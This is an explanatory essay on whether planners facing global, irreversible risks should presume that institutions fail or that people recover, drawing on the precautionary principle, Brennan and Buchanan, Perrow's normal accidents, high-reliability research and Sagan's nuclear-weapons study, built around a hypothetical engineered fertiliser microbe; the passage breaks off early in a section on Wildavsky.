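# Fallible institutions, human resilience and precaution against global, irreversible risks

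## The question and the terms it needs

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could seriously damage human well-being across the whole world, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a large asteroid impact. People rely on governments, companies, markets and treaties to protect them from most of these dangers, so anyone who plans for them has to judge how well such institutions work. Some writers hold that planners should presume these institutions will fail, and presume it more firmly as the task gets more complicated. Others reply that people have adapted to almost every disaster so far and rebuilt afterwards. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have also argued over whether a small chance of a permanent, worldwide loss calls for action before there is proof, or for the same weighing of costs and benefits that governments apply to dams and drugs.

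A hypothetical case brings these disputes together. A company has engineered a microbe that makes fertiliser from air, cheaply enough to matter to poor farmers. Several biologists believe that if the microbe escaped the factory, it could spread permanently through soils worldwide and ruin the crops people live on. They cannot prove this or quantify the risk. A new government agency must license the factories, inspect their seals and close any that leak. It has a statute, a budget and some capable staff, but it has never yet had to close a factory. A government planner must decide whether the company may build. What should she assume about the agency?

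If she assumes that the agency will do its job, the fertiliser is probably worth having. If she assumes that it may not, the same facts about the microbe favour building fewer factories, adding a second barrier that holds even without inspections, or waiting a few years.

Biologists have already faced a danger of this kind. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how leading scientists called in 2024 for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all existing life. They thought such organisms would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Somebody would have to enforce even a halt, so the doubt about institutions applies whether the work stops or continues.

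An institution here is a lasting arrangement of rules and organisations that shapes what people do. The agency, the company, the fertiliser market and any treaty on engineered microbes are all institutions. A planner who distrusts the agency will usually end up relying on another institution, perhaps the company's own safety staff, its insurer or a court, and then has to ask the same question about that one.

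### How far a harm reaches and how long it lasts

The term "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp boundary. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) applies it to events severe enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes two numerical thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today. Under the threshold of 10 million deaths, an influenza pandemic could count as global even if some region escaped it, as Bostrom and Ćirković explained in a passage quoted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*.

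An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the term its standard definition, and his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) refined it to cover the destruction of the potential for *desirable* future development. The word "desirable" makes the definition depend on values. Bostrom's later typology counts any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that this puts a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions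 and finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to. Congress avoided this difficulty by defining existential risk in the U.S. Code as only the potential for human extinction.

The planner needs only the undisputed cases, which are extinction and a collapse from which nobody could ever rebuild. Both are forms of ruin, a loss after which no recovery or further attempt is possible.

A harm can be global without being irreversible. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by the size of the affected group (a person, a locality or the world) and by whether the harm is "endurable" or "terminal" for that group. His example of a global but endurable harm is the thinning of the ozone layer, and he puts a world war with conventional weapons in the same class, horrible as that would be. The 1918 influenza also belongs there, because humanity recovered from it even though it killed between 1% and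 5% of the world's population, by the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh collects.

A disaster can also be local but terminal. Bostrom's example is genocide that annihilates a people, as happened to several indigenous nations of the Americas. Disease also did irreparable damage there. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population. The loss of a whole nation was permanent, though most of the world did not feel it.

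*A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), criticises Bostrom's grid because an early version had no place for a harm that starts with one person, does not kill and lasts indefinitely, such as a survivable mutation passed to every later generation. The essay proposes splitting a risk's scope into a spatial part and a temporal part. This split is useful for the fertiliser microbe, because a strain that spread worldwide but died out in two winters would pose a different problem from one that stayed in a single valley for ever.

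### Resilience of people, societies and the species

Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm, learn from it and recover. Writers often don't say whose capacity they mean, but the evidence differs depending on whose it is.

A woman who loses her house in a flood and is back at work within the year is resilient, but she has usually recovered within a society that still functions, with a hospital, a bank and relatives in the next town. A society is resilient if it keeps food, power and law going through a disaster or restores them afterwards. The human species can survive with far less. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

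The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, imagined a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people. At today's numbers, about 80 million people would remain and the species might well go on, but hardly any present society would survive in recognisable form. Bostrom points out, for another purpose, that the world wars and the influenza of 1918 barely show on a graph of world population. That graph is evidence about the species, and studies of people after floods and bereavements are evidence about individuals. Neither is strong evidence about whether a shattered society would rebuild, which may be the most important question for a global disaster.

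### Forecast, design rule and burden of proof

People often confuse three forms of doubt about institutions. One is a forecast that an agency will probably fail. This is a factual claim, and a good record across comparable agencies would be evidence against it. Theories of why organisations fail support such forecasts. According to normal accident theory, for example, some accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts interact in complex ways and failures spread quickly.

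The planner can follow a design rule without predicting that the agency will fail. An engineer who builds a bridge to carry several times its expected load does not think it would otherwise fall down, and the planner can likewise think the agency rather good and still want a barrier behind it. If the loss from failure would be a thousand times the cost of a reliable backup, the backup is worth buying even when the agency succeeds 99 times in 100, because the expected loss without it is ten times its cost. A list of institutional successes therefore does not refute the design rule unless the successes are frequent enough to bring the expected loss below the cost of the backup.

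A burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and what happens if nobody can. Courts acquit defendants when the prosecution has not proved guilt, but an acquittal does not establish innocence. If the burden falls on those who claim that a new agency will succeed, its lack of a track record counts against it even though nobody has shown that it would fail, and this can decide the whole case. It is still hard to say how much evidence should be enough, because an agency can hardly show that it would close a leaking factory before a factory leaks.

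Under the presumption of fallibility, planners act as if an institution may fail at its task until there is good evidence that it will not. The presumption combines the design rule with the burden of proof. It does not depend on the forecast, though a bad record would strengthen it. People who reject it because most institutions work most of the time have refuted only the forecast.

### The weak and the strong precautionary principle

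The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a serious possible harm before the evidence is conclusive. Some of these rules are much stronger than others. They all concern the hazard itself, unlike the presumption of fallibility, which concerns those who manage it.

The usual example of a weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it forbids states to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A state may still decline to act because a measure costs too much for what it achieves, and states need to act only as far as their capabilities allow. Under the Rio wording, the planner may let the company build, and she may also insist on better seals even though the biologists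 cannot prove that the microbe would spread.

The strong version came out of a meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting, and its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records that 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists took part. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims with the difficult task of proving what hurt them.

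The Wingspread statement requires more than the Rio text at almost every point. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would be neither serious nor irreversible. Precautionary measures *should* then be taken, even if some causal links are not fully established scientifically, and the statement sets no limit on their cost. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. The process must be open, informed and democratic, include the people who may be affected, and examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. Under this version, the fertiliser company would have to show that the microbe was harmless before it built anything, and the planner would have to consider other ways of feeding the soil.

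The participants also declared that existing environmental regulation had failed to protect people and nature adequately. Their short statement thus contains a verdict on the record of institutions, as well as a rule for acting and a burden of proof. But that burden falls on the company and concerns the microbe, and the untested agency would still have to judge the company's evidence.

### Why ordinary risk management can live with mistakes

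Agencies, companies and courts often make mistakes, and societies mostly cope without any special principle. They cope because people learn from their mistakes, because insurance, taxes and damages spread the loss until it is bearable, and because people who escaped the harm help the victims. The Rio Declaration itself relies on such remedies. Under Principle 13, states commit to develop laws on liability and compensation for victims of pollution, and under Principle 18, the international community is to make every effort to help states in a sudden emergency.

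A disaster that affects the whole world leaves no one outside it to help, and removes most ways of spreading the losses. An insurer can pay for one burnt house because thousands of other policyholders had no fire that year. If every house burns, no one is left to pay in, and no neighbour has a spare room. But disasters can be global to different degrees. One can pass the threshold of 10 million deaths and still leave whole continents able to send food and doctors, and even a harm that reaches everyone may not reach them all at once.

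When harm is irreversible, there is no second attempt, so learning from the mistake loses most of its use. If the microbe sterilises one valley for good, people in other valleys can learn from this and close their factories, but the first valley will not recover. Compensation is similarly limited, because money can support the survivors of a destroyed community but cannot bring the community back.

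A harm that is both global and irreversible leaves no unaffected place to turn to. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error had shaped the way people deal with earthquakes, epidemics and accidents such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, but that it cannot work for existential risks because they give no opportunity to learn from errors. He added that we cannot necessarily rely on institutions that developed from experience with other sorts of risk. That leaves anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that precautions would have to be sufficiently right the first time, and that few institutions can work consistently at that level. His argument is strongest for the final disaster. An agency can still learn from small leaks and near misses, provided that they come first and resemble the disaster closely enough.

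### Four positions

Two of the main positions on the planner's question are about what she can expect of institutions and people, and two are about how she should decide. A person can therefore hold one of each kind without contradiction.

- **Presumption of institutional failure:** she should plan as if the agency may fail, and demand better evidence of its competence as task complexity grows, that is, as more steps, actors and interactions have to go right and become harder to foresee.
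- **Presumption of resilience:** people have adapted to and recovered from so many harms that she should expect them to do so again, and should protect that capacity before she tries to foresee every danger.
- **Precaution:** where a harm could be worldwide and permanent she should act before the evidence is conclusive, because no later gain can make up for ruin.
- **Cost-benefit weighing:** even a possible extinction belongs on the same scale as the fertiliser's benefits and the dangers of going without it, and she should estimate its probability and its size as she would for any other loss.

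## The case for presuming that institutions fail as tasks grow more complex

The fertiliser agency might fail to close a leaking factory because its staff would lose out from the closure, because nobody at the agency knew about the leak, or because one of the forty actions needed to close the factory went wrong. Economists and political philosophers have studied the incentive problem, students of complex systems have studied the knowledge problem, and sociologists have studied breakdowns in long chains of action. The case for presuming failure is strongest when it combines all this work, because solving one problem leaves the others in place.

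### Designing for knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume accepted a maxim of the political writers of his day, that anyone who designs a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave who cares only for his private interest. But he found it strange that the maxim should be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact". He thought most people are fairly honest in private but behave worse in groups, because a man who serves his party can count on its approval whatever outsiders think of him, so honour restrains him less. Where an assembly decides by majority, self-interest needs to sway only the majority for the whole body to act as if nobody in it cared about the public.

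Hume also described a case in which a crude use of the maxim gives the wrong forecast. The House of Commons controlled the king's money and could have taken his powers one by one by attaching conditions to each grant. Hume supposed that Cicero or Tacitus would have expected it to do so. It held back because the Crown had many offices to give out and enough members wanted one. So a planner who presumes fallibility should look for the interests that restrain an institution as well as those that tempt it. The agency's inspectors may dread closing a factory, but a rival firm or an insurer may be eager for it to close.

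The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave the maxim its modern defence in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They compare the design of rules to a contract with a builder. Someone who wants a house will choose a builder with a good name, and may well think him honest. When she has a lawyer draw up the contract, she still assumes, as a rule of design rather than a forecast, that the builder will cheat her if he can, because the contract is meant to cover that case.

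More surprisingly, they claim that designers should assume worse behaviour than the average even when they know the average exactly. Suppose that half of all monopolists restrict output as much as maximises their profit, and the other half, out of public spirit, do not restrict it at all. The average restriction is then half that of a greedy monopolist. Because the loss to society grows with the square of the restriction, a monopolist who behaved this way would do only a quarter of the greedy one's harm. But the true average is half the greedy one's harm, since half of the monopolists do that harm and the rest do none. Judging monopoly by average behaviour would therefore underestimate the damage by 50%. To get the right figure from a single imagined monopolist, designers would have to assume one who restricts output about 70% as much as a greedy one.

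The same reasoning applies wherever bad conduct does more harm than equally good conduct does good. A permanent, worldwide loss is an extreme case. One careless inspector could let the microbe escape permanently, and no number of exceptionally careful colleagues could make up for it afterwards.

Brennan and Buchanan add that bad behaviour spreads. In one of their examples, each of two people gains one dollar by exploiting a partner who cooperates, and saves twenty dollars by refusing to cooperate with a partner who also refuses. A mildly generous person will cooperate only if she expects about 90% of the people she meets to do the same. A small minority of cheats can therefore make everyone else act like cheats in self-defence. Brennan and Buchanan also expect positions of power to attract those who want power most, much as a monopoly sold at auction would tend to go to the bidder who intended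 to extract the most profit from it.

Brennan and Buchanan admit that rules designed to restrain knaves also restrain good officials. A constitutional ban on budget deficits stops reckless politicians, but it also stops a far-sighted one from borrowing in a slump. A statute that let the fertiliser agency close factories only after a court hearing would protect firms from corrupt inspectors but delay honest ones during a leak. Distrust of officials is therefore not always a reason for more safety rules.

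Other critics hold that people who are treated as knaves become knaves. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, an article in the journal *Public Choice*, argues instead that politics corrupts people under any constitution, and that constraints and guardrails cultivate virtue better than their absence does. Both sides make claims about how officials respond to suspicion, which analogies with builders and monopolists cannot settle. But the critics' objection is weaker against a physical barrier, such as a second wall around the factory, than against a rule that makes inspectors account for every hour, because the wall does not imply that anyone is dishonest.

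### Bad outcomes that nobody can profitably correct

Institutions can fail even when nobody in them acts in bad faith. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, asks why large and obvious improvements sometimes go unmade for years. He sorts the causes into three groups: the people who decide would not benefit, the people who decide cannot tell which information to trust, or everyone is stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium. In a bad Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing course alone, even though all would be better off changing together.

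Scientific publishing is an example of such a trap. Universities hire researchers who publish in prestigious journals, and these journals prefer new discoveries to repetitions of old experiments, so a researcher who spent her career checking other people's results would struggle to find a job. A university that hired on different grounds would give up a signal that every other university uses, and a journal that filled its pages with repetitions would lose prestige. All of them may want more checking, but none can get it by acting alone, and a newcomer who sees the problem has no way to earn a living by solving it.

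Yudkowsky's main example is the intravenous mixture that American hospitals fed for decades to babies who could not digest food. Its only fat was soybean oil. He cites a comparison in which 9% of 42 babies given fish oil died or needed a new liver, against 37% of 49 given soybean oil. Doctors at one Boston hospital had a better mixture, but the law forbade its sale across state lines, and few people outside the field understood the chemistry well enough to protest. American hospitals did eventually adopt other simple precautions, such as hand-washing before inserting certain tubes, but only after many avoidable deaths. Yudkowsky reports that infections from those tubes then fell by 43%.

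*Inadequate Equilibria* makes a narrower claim than its reputation suggests. Its summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, describes its aim as guessing where society will *or won't* be effective at pursuing some widely desired goal. Yudkowsky warns that a person who sees the same brokenness everywhere has stopped looking. His method supports a forecast about a particular agency, and the planner could apply it to hers by asking whether anyone gains by finding a leak, whether that person can prove it to someone with power, and whether that second person can act without waiting for everyone else.

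The answers tend to be discouraging for dangers to the whole species. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, explained why in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He starts from a gap between what protection is worth to everyone and what it is worth to whoever pays for it. People not yet born would lose most from extinction, but they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue, so their interests count only as far as living people choose to care about them.

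States can also wait for one another to pay for protection against global risks. Suppose a network for detecting new diseases would cost a country one billion dollars and spare the world twenty billion dollars of expected harm. If 2% of that harm would fall on the country, the network is worth only 400 million dollars to its people, so a selfish government will not build it. Every other government may reason the same way, leaving the network unbuilt even though its benefit to the world would be twenty times its cost.

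Leigh argues that companies earn profits and states gain strategic advantage by increasing dangerous capabilities, such as those of advanced AI and biotechnology, while rivals and later generations share the benefits of safeguards. Risk depends on the balance between capability and defence, so it can rise even as spending on safety grows if spending on capability grows faster. Governments also have no long record to use in estimating such risks, and officials get little credit for preventing disasters. Voters gain almost nothing by studying the matter, since one vote will hardly change the outcome.

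Leigh says that his account of the unborn depends on giving moral weight to future people. The other forces would operate even if only the living counted. The size of the spending shortfall depends on how economists value a small chance of extinction, and their methods differ a good deal. Leigh has explained why societies buy too little protection, but he hasn't shown that the protection they buy will fail. The fertiliser agency already has a budget, but his account gives the planner a reason to expect that budget to shrink after ten quiet years, when people no longer notice the agency's success.

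### Governing a system from the inside

Even with perfect incentives, an institution's staff would still have to know what to do. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, call the governance of global dangers fallible and reflexive. It is fallible because the world is more complicated than the people trying to govern it can understand. It is reflexive because the governing body is part of that world, so its actions change what it is trying to control and in turn affect the body itself.

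The COVID-19 pandemic is an example of institutions failing at a complex task. Some authorities spoke too confidently at the start. When they turned out to be wrong, people concluded that the authorities were incompetent, and some refused masks, tests or vaccines. Infections rose, governments imposed stronger measures, and people protested against them. An epidemiologist who modelled only the virus would have missed these reactions by the public and governments.

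Fisher and Sandberg treat global dangers, and the societies that face them, as complex adaptive networks. In these networks, people, organisations and natural processes respond to one another without central control, and a small change can spread and grow without warning. Fisher and Sandberg borrow a distinction between complicated and complex problems from the political scientists Tom Pegram and Julia Kreienkamp. A complicated problem may have many parts, but they stand in fixed relations, so officials can trace each effect to its cause and write a rule for it. In a complex problem, causes interact and feed back on themselves, and the same rule may work one year and fail the next. Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, similarly argued that two banks that look identical can have very different effects when they collapse, depending on who is connected to them.

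From this picture they derive five conditions that they consider necessary for governing such dangers.

- **Recognition:** leaders accept that they cannot have certainty or full control, which is hard for politicians whom voters reward for sounding sure.
- **Flexibility and speed:** decisions can change as fast as the danger does.
- **Integrated monitoring and action:** people watch a few key signs and act on what they find. This is harder than it sounds, because an indicator that becomes a target soon stops being a good indicator, as people learn to satisfy the measure and neglect its purpose.
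- **Cooperation and coordination:** individuals, groups and states work together, although the least enthusiastic party often sets the limit on what they agree.
- **Resilience and preparedness:** somebody has paid in advance for the means to recover or to change course.

Fisher and Sandberg then score fourteen proposed approaches against these conditions, and three meet all five. One comes from supply chain management and balances central control against letting partners organise themselves. Under another, called adaptive policies for handling deep uncertainty, officials adopt a policy and prepare to change it if circumstances worsen. The third extends this into a map of alternative courses of action, with agreed triggers for switching between them. Fisher and Sandberg judge adaptive policies the most promising. Approaches based on resilience, or on finding points where a small push has a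 large effect, come close. Others do much worse, including a proposal simply to disperse authority, which meets only one condition.

They know of no existing system of governance that meets all five conditions. They therefore consider it dangerous to follow a report for the Global Challenges Foundation that advises strengthening the existing global institutions instead of inventing new ones.

This conclusion is stronger than Fisher and Sandberg's evidence. The scores are their own judgements of written proposals, most of which are planning methods that have never been used to govern a global danger. A plan that satisfies every condition on paper may still fail when a government has to fund it. And if the conditions are necessary, no existing institution could have managed a global danger well except by luck, so a few clear successes would be strong evidence that they are not. Fisher and Sandberg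 also mention evidence that simple methods can cope with complex surroundings. Rice farmers in Bali have survived centuries of politics and war by copying their most successful neighbours. Their argument does support doubt about any institution that relies on prediction alone, since officials cannot list in advance every way in which the system will react to them.

Some of the ignorance comes from how people think. *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’ Our Global Governance System* (Day 2024), a note for the United Nations University, lists habits of mind that lead people to neglect huge future risks. People favour the present, judge a danger by whether they have lived through something like it, and cannot care a thousand times more about a harm that is a thousand times larger. They also wait for a scientific consensus that may take decades, and react to one crisis after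 another. Reforms then tend to be small fixes, and Day observes that each one adds another layer of bureaucracy and coordination. If he is right, these fixes are part of the reason institutions become more complex.

### The arithmetic of steps and backups

The number of layers matters because small chances of failure add up quickly. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, that every step must succeed, and that failures are independent, meaning that one makes no other more or less likely. The probability that ten steps all succeed is then 0.99^10, or about 90%. With a hundred steps it falls to about 37%, so the task fails more often than not even though everyone involved is competent.

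Engineers usually address this problem by adding a backup for every step. A step with an independent backup fails only if both copies fail, which happens once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 100. The hundred-step task then succeeds 99% of the time. This large improvement depends on the copies failing independently.

Backups often do not fail independently. A flood can disable both pumps, and an inspector's deputy may have learned the same wrong procedure from the same teacher. This is called common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. If, for illustration, a step fails once in 100 attempts and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that also disables the backup, then both fail for this reason in one attempt in 1,000. Independent failures of the two coincide in only about one attempt in 12,000.

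| Arrangement | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No backups | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| One independent backup for each step | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| One backup, but a tenth of failures hit both copies | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Two backups, but a tenth of failures hit all three copies | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The hundred-step task is about ten times more likely to fail with the shared causes than without them. A third copy of a safeguard barely helps, and neither would a hundredth, because the same flood would disable them all. At that point the planner should spend her money on a different kind of safeguard, such as using a microbe that cannot live without a chemical found only in the factory.

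In one respect, these calculations make complex tasks look easier than they are, because they count steps but leave out how steps affect one another. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950, so someone who has checked every part may still have checked very few of the combinations.

The sums also assume that every step must succeed, which is unfair to institutions that have backups. If ten inspectors visit a factory independently and each spots a leak only half the time, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand leaks. Adding people makes failure more likely when all of them must succeed, but less likely when any one of them is enough. A second attempt is also a backup, if a worker notices the failed step and can try again before any harm is done. So a planner cannot judge how far to distrust an institution from the number of its parts alone.

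### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents based on how a system's parts interact and how much time people have to intervene. He began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, and wrote a paper on its organisational causes for the President's commission of inquiry. Perrow argued in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and the book *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually produce accidents that nobody could have foreseen, however hard the staff try.

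The accident at Three Mile Island began when a little water got into an air line while workers were clearing a blocked filter. The pumps that carried heat away from the reactor stopped, and three emergency pumps started at once, as designed. But two days earlier, someone had closed a valve on each of the two emergency lines for maintenance and had not reopened them. The second line was a backup for the first, but the same lapse had blocked both, so no water got through.

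Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water drained away for more than two hours. Meanwhile, steam pushed up the reading on the gauge they used to judge the water level, so they believed that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, but the containment building, the last and simplest of the barriers, held in almost all the radioactive material.

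Each failure was minor, and engineers had planned for most of them individually. The operators could not cope because parts affected one another in unfamiliar ways that nobody could see at the time, a property Perrow called interactive complexity. *Normal Accidents*, a summary on the U.S. government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes it as a condition in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action.

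Tight coupling makes matters worse because one part's failure spreads to others before anyone can step in. AHRQ PSNet considers many healthcare organisations complex, but only hospitals tightly coupled as well. Perrow contrasted a dam with a university. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers understand how it can fail even if they cannot stop the water once it breaks. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so somebody can find a substitute for a sick lecturer or reverse a dean's bad decision the following month.

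In systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, operators on the spot need freedom to improvise because nobody can predict the interactions, but the centre also needs to control everyone's actions closely because failures spread so fast. Perrow thought that an organisation could not allow that freedom and keep that control at the same time. Added safeguards can also backfire, since they bring new parts and new interactions. Perrow noted that tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

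*Perrow's `System Accidents'*, an essay that applies Perrow's theory to aviation, objects that complexity and coupling do not produce accidents without a trigger. The theory gives no rate for these triggers, so an accident that is "inevitable" might happen in ten years or in ten thousand. Investigators can also reason backwards, because any system looks complex and tightly coupled to someone who has traced in detail how it failed. The theory is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting whether a given one will fail.

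### The reply from aircraft carriers

In the 1980s a group of researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, looked for organisations that by Perrow's reasoning should have had many accidents but had very few. They spent long periods observing air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. The psychologist Karl Weick joined Roberts in developing the ideas. *High reliability organizations (2019)*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, describes the approach's purpose as finding and changing the behaviours, organisational habits and regulations that make accidents more likely.

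On an aircraft carrier, jets take off and land within moments of each other on a short, moving runway, next to fuel and explosives, and a large share of the crew is young and new to the job each year. The researchers saw several people watching each critical action, ready to speak up. Anyone on deck, however junior, could halt a landing. In a much-repeated story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and they commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

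Their answer to Perrow's bind was training. Weick argued that an organisation can first teach everyone the same assumptions and habits and then let them act alone, since their actions will tend to fit together. Authority can also shift, as it did on the carrier, where the crew obeyed rank on quiet days but deferred to whoever knew most about the problem when the pace rose.

According to Scott Sagan's summary of the school, high reliability depends on leaders who put safety first, backups, a shared culture that lets people make decisions on the spot, and constant learning from practice, simulation and mistakes. These researchers thought that good organisation could make up for well-known human weaknesses, and did not assume that people are unusually rational.

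The evidence has a weakness, because the researchers picked organisations that already had good records and then described what they did. To learn whether commending honest sailors prevents crashes, they would also have to look for aircraft carriers and airlines that commended honesty and still had crashes. Accidents had also shaped the rules these crews followed. American naval aviation lost hundreds of aircraft a year in the early 1950s, and many of its safe habits date from the effort to stop these losses.

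### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against each other by studying how the United States had handled its nuclear weapons, a case that ought to have favoured the optimists. The armed forces had enormous budgets, strict discipline, layers of backups and every reason to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. If such an organisation had a hidden history of dangerous failures, Perrow's theory would have passed a hard test.

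Sagan found many such failures in formerly classified archives. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons got lost and flew into the Soviet warning network. Air Force officers tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders. An unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for the bombs on his aircraft. There were also false warnings of attack.

*The Limits of Safety* describes a crash in Greenland that shows how a backup can create a danger of its own. The United States had built a radar station at Thule to warn of Soviet missiles. Commanders kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby so that, if contact with the station was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar or the equipment had merely broken down. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board.

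The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Had there been one, or had the aircraft hit the station, commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber together. From the United States, this would have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack. The bomber, which was there to prevent a false alarm, could therefore have caused a convincing one. Calculations of how much safety backups add leave out this kind of harm, because they are based on the assumption that a backup can do nothing worse than fail.

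*Limits of safety*, Sagan's own abstract, gives three reasons why there is a limit to how safe nuclear organisations can become. The organisations are so complex that added backups often hide common-cause failures. Their systems are tightly coupled, so one failure soon causes others. People also protect their own interests, which limits what anyone learns from accidents and near-accidents. For instance, crashes of bombers carrying nuclear weapons disappeared from the official histories. Sagan concluded that his evidence favoured normal accident theory, and expected states new to nuclear weapons to run even greater risks.

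A supporter of the high-reliability school can answer that decades passed without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war, and that people or devices caught each failure in time. This reply has some force, because we would expect to see near-accidents if the layers of defence were working. But it fits the Thule accident less well. Engineers had designed the bombs there not to produce a nuclear explosion if their explosives went off by accident, and that design, rather than an alert crew, prevented one. Someone who presumes that institutions are fallible would welcome this as an argument for physical safeguards that hold even after the organisation has failed.

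### Complexity or lack of practice

Perrow blamed the structure of the system, while the carrier researchers found crews who managed a dangerous structure through constant practice. They may have been describing different parts of the same problem. Carriers launch and recover aircraft on many days of the year, air traffic controllers guide thousands of flights a day, and most of their mistakes are small enough to notice, survive and discuss. The operators at Three Mile Island also had plenty of practice at running a reactor, but none at handling the combination of failures they faced on the morning of the accident.

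Markets offer further evidence that complexity alone does not explain failure. Feeding a large city takes millions of steps by people who mostly do not know one another, and it works nearly every day. If a lorry breaks down, a shop sells something else. The system is loosely coupled because traders have alternatives and time, and they also practise daily and learn of their errors quickly. A much simpler task can fail without these conditions. Closing a single factory might take only a few steps, but the new agency could still fail because nobody there has ever had to overrule a powerful company in an emergency.

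Air traffic control fits both explanations, so it is hard to use as a test. Controllers practise constantly. They also keep aircraft well apart, which gives others time to respond to one pilot's mistake, and Perrow thought that better organisation and technology had reduced complexity and coupling there. Practice seems to have taught people which parts of the system to simplify. If so, complexity depends partly on how much experience people have had with the system. Perrow's definition of complexity suggests this too, because it includes unfamiliar interactions.

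Besides any skill it builds, practice provides evidence of how often an institution fails. If an agency has closed ten leaking factories without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, since an agency with that rate would complete ten closures without a failure one time in twenty. To lower that upper limit to 1%, it would need about 300 closures in a row without a failure. An aircraft carrier's crew can complete 300 landings in days, but an agency that guards against a once-in-a-century disaster will never have that many comparable trials.

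Crews learn from mistakes only if somebody reports them, a condition that the carrier studies could easily take for granted. Sagan found in the archives that officers with careers to protect often had reason not to report mistakes, so decades of handling nuclear weapons taught less than they might have. The sailor's lost tool and the crash omitted from the official history are both cases from the same country's armed forces, in services with long experience of dangerous work.

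For global and irreversible dangers, both explanations mostly predict failure, because the tasks are complex and nobody has rehearsed the final emergency, but the remedies differ. If complexity is the main problem, the planner should license fewer factories, reduce the number of steps needed to close one, and keep the microbe farther from the nearest field. If the main problem is lack of practice, she should make the agency shut down a working factory every few months, unannounced, and reward whoever reports what went wrong. She would soon learn from these drills whether the inspectors can find the valves and whether the company will obey an order, but not how the microbe would behave outside the factory.

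## The case for presuming that people adapt and recover

Surprise shutdowns at a working factory are a form of trial and error. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that most safety comes from trial and error. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that it usually does better to learn from errors and recover from them. Like Perrow, he doubted that officials can foresee how things will go wrong. He concluded that they should rely less on foresight.

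### Trial and error against trial without error

Wildavsky gave an early version of the argument in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* written four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began. Some readers might have thought that the accident refuted his recent article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". He replied that his opponents wanted to forbid any trial without a guarantee against error. Such a rule would have stopped the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, and people discover their faults by using them, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. A developer can hardly give such a guarantee anyway, because critics can always think of another way harm might occur.

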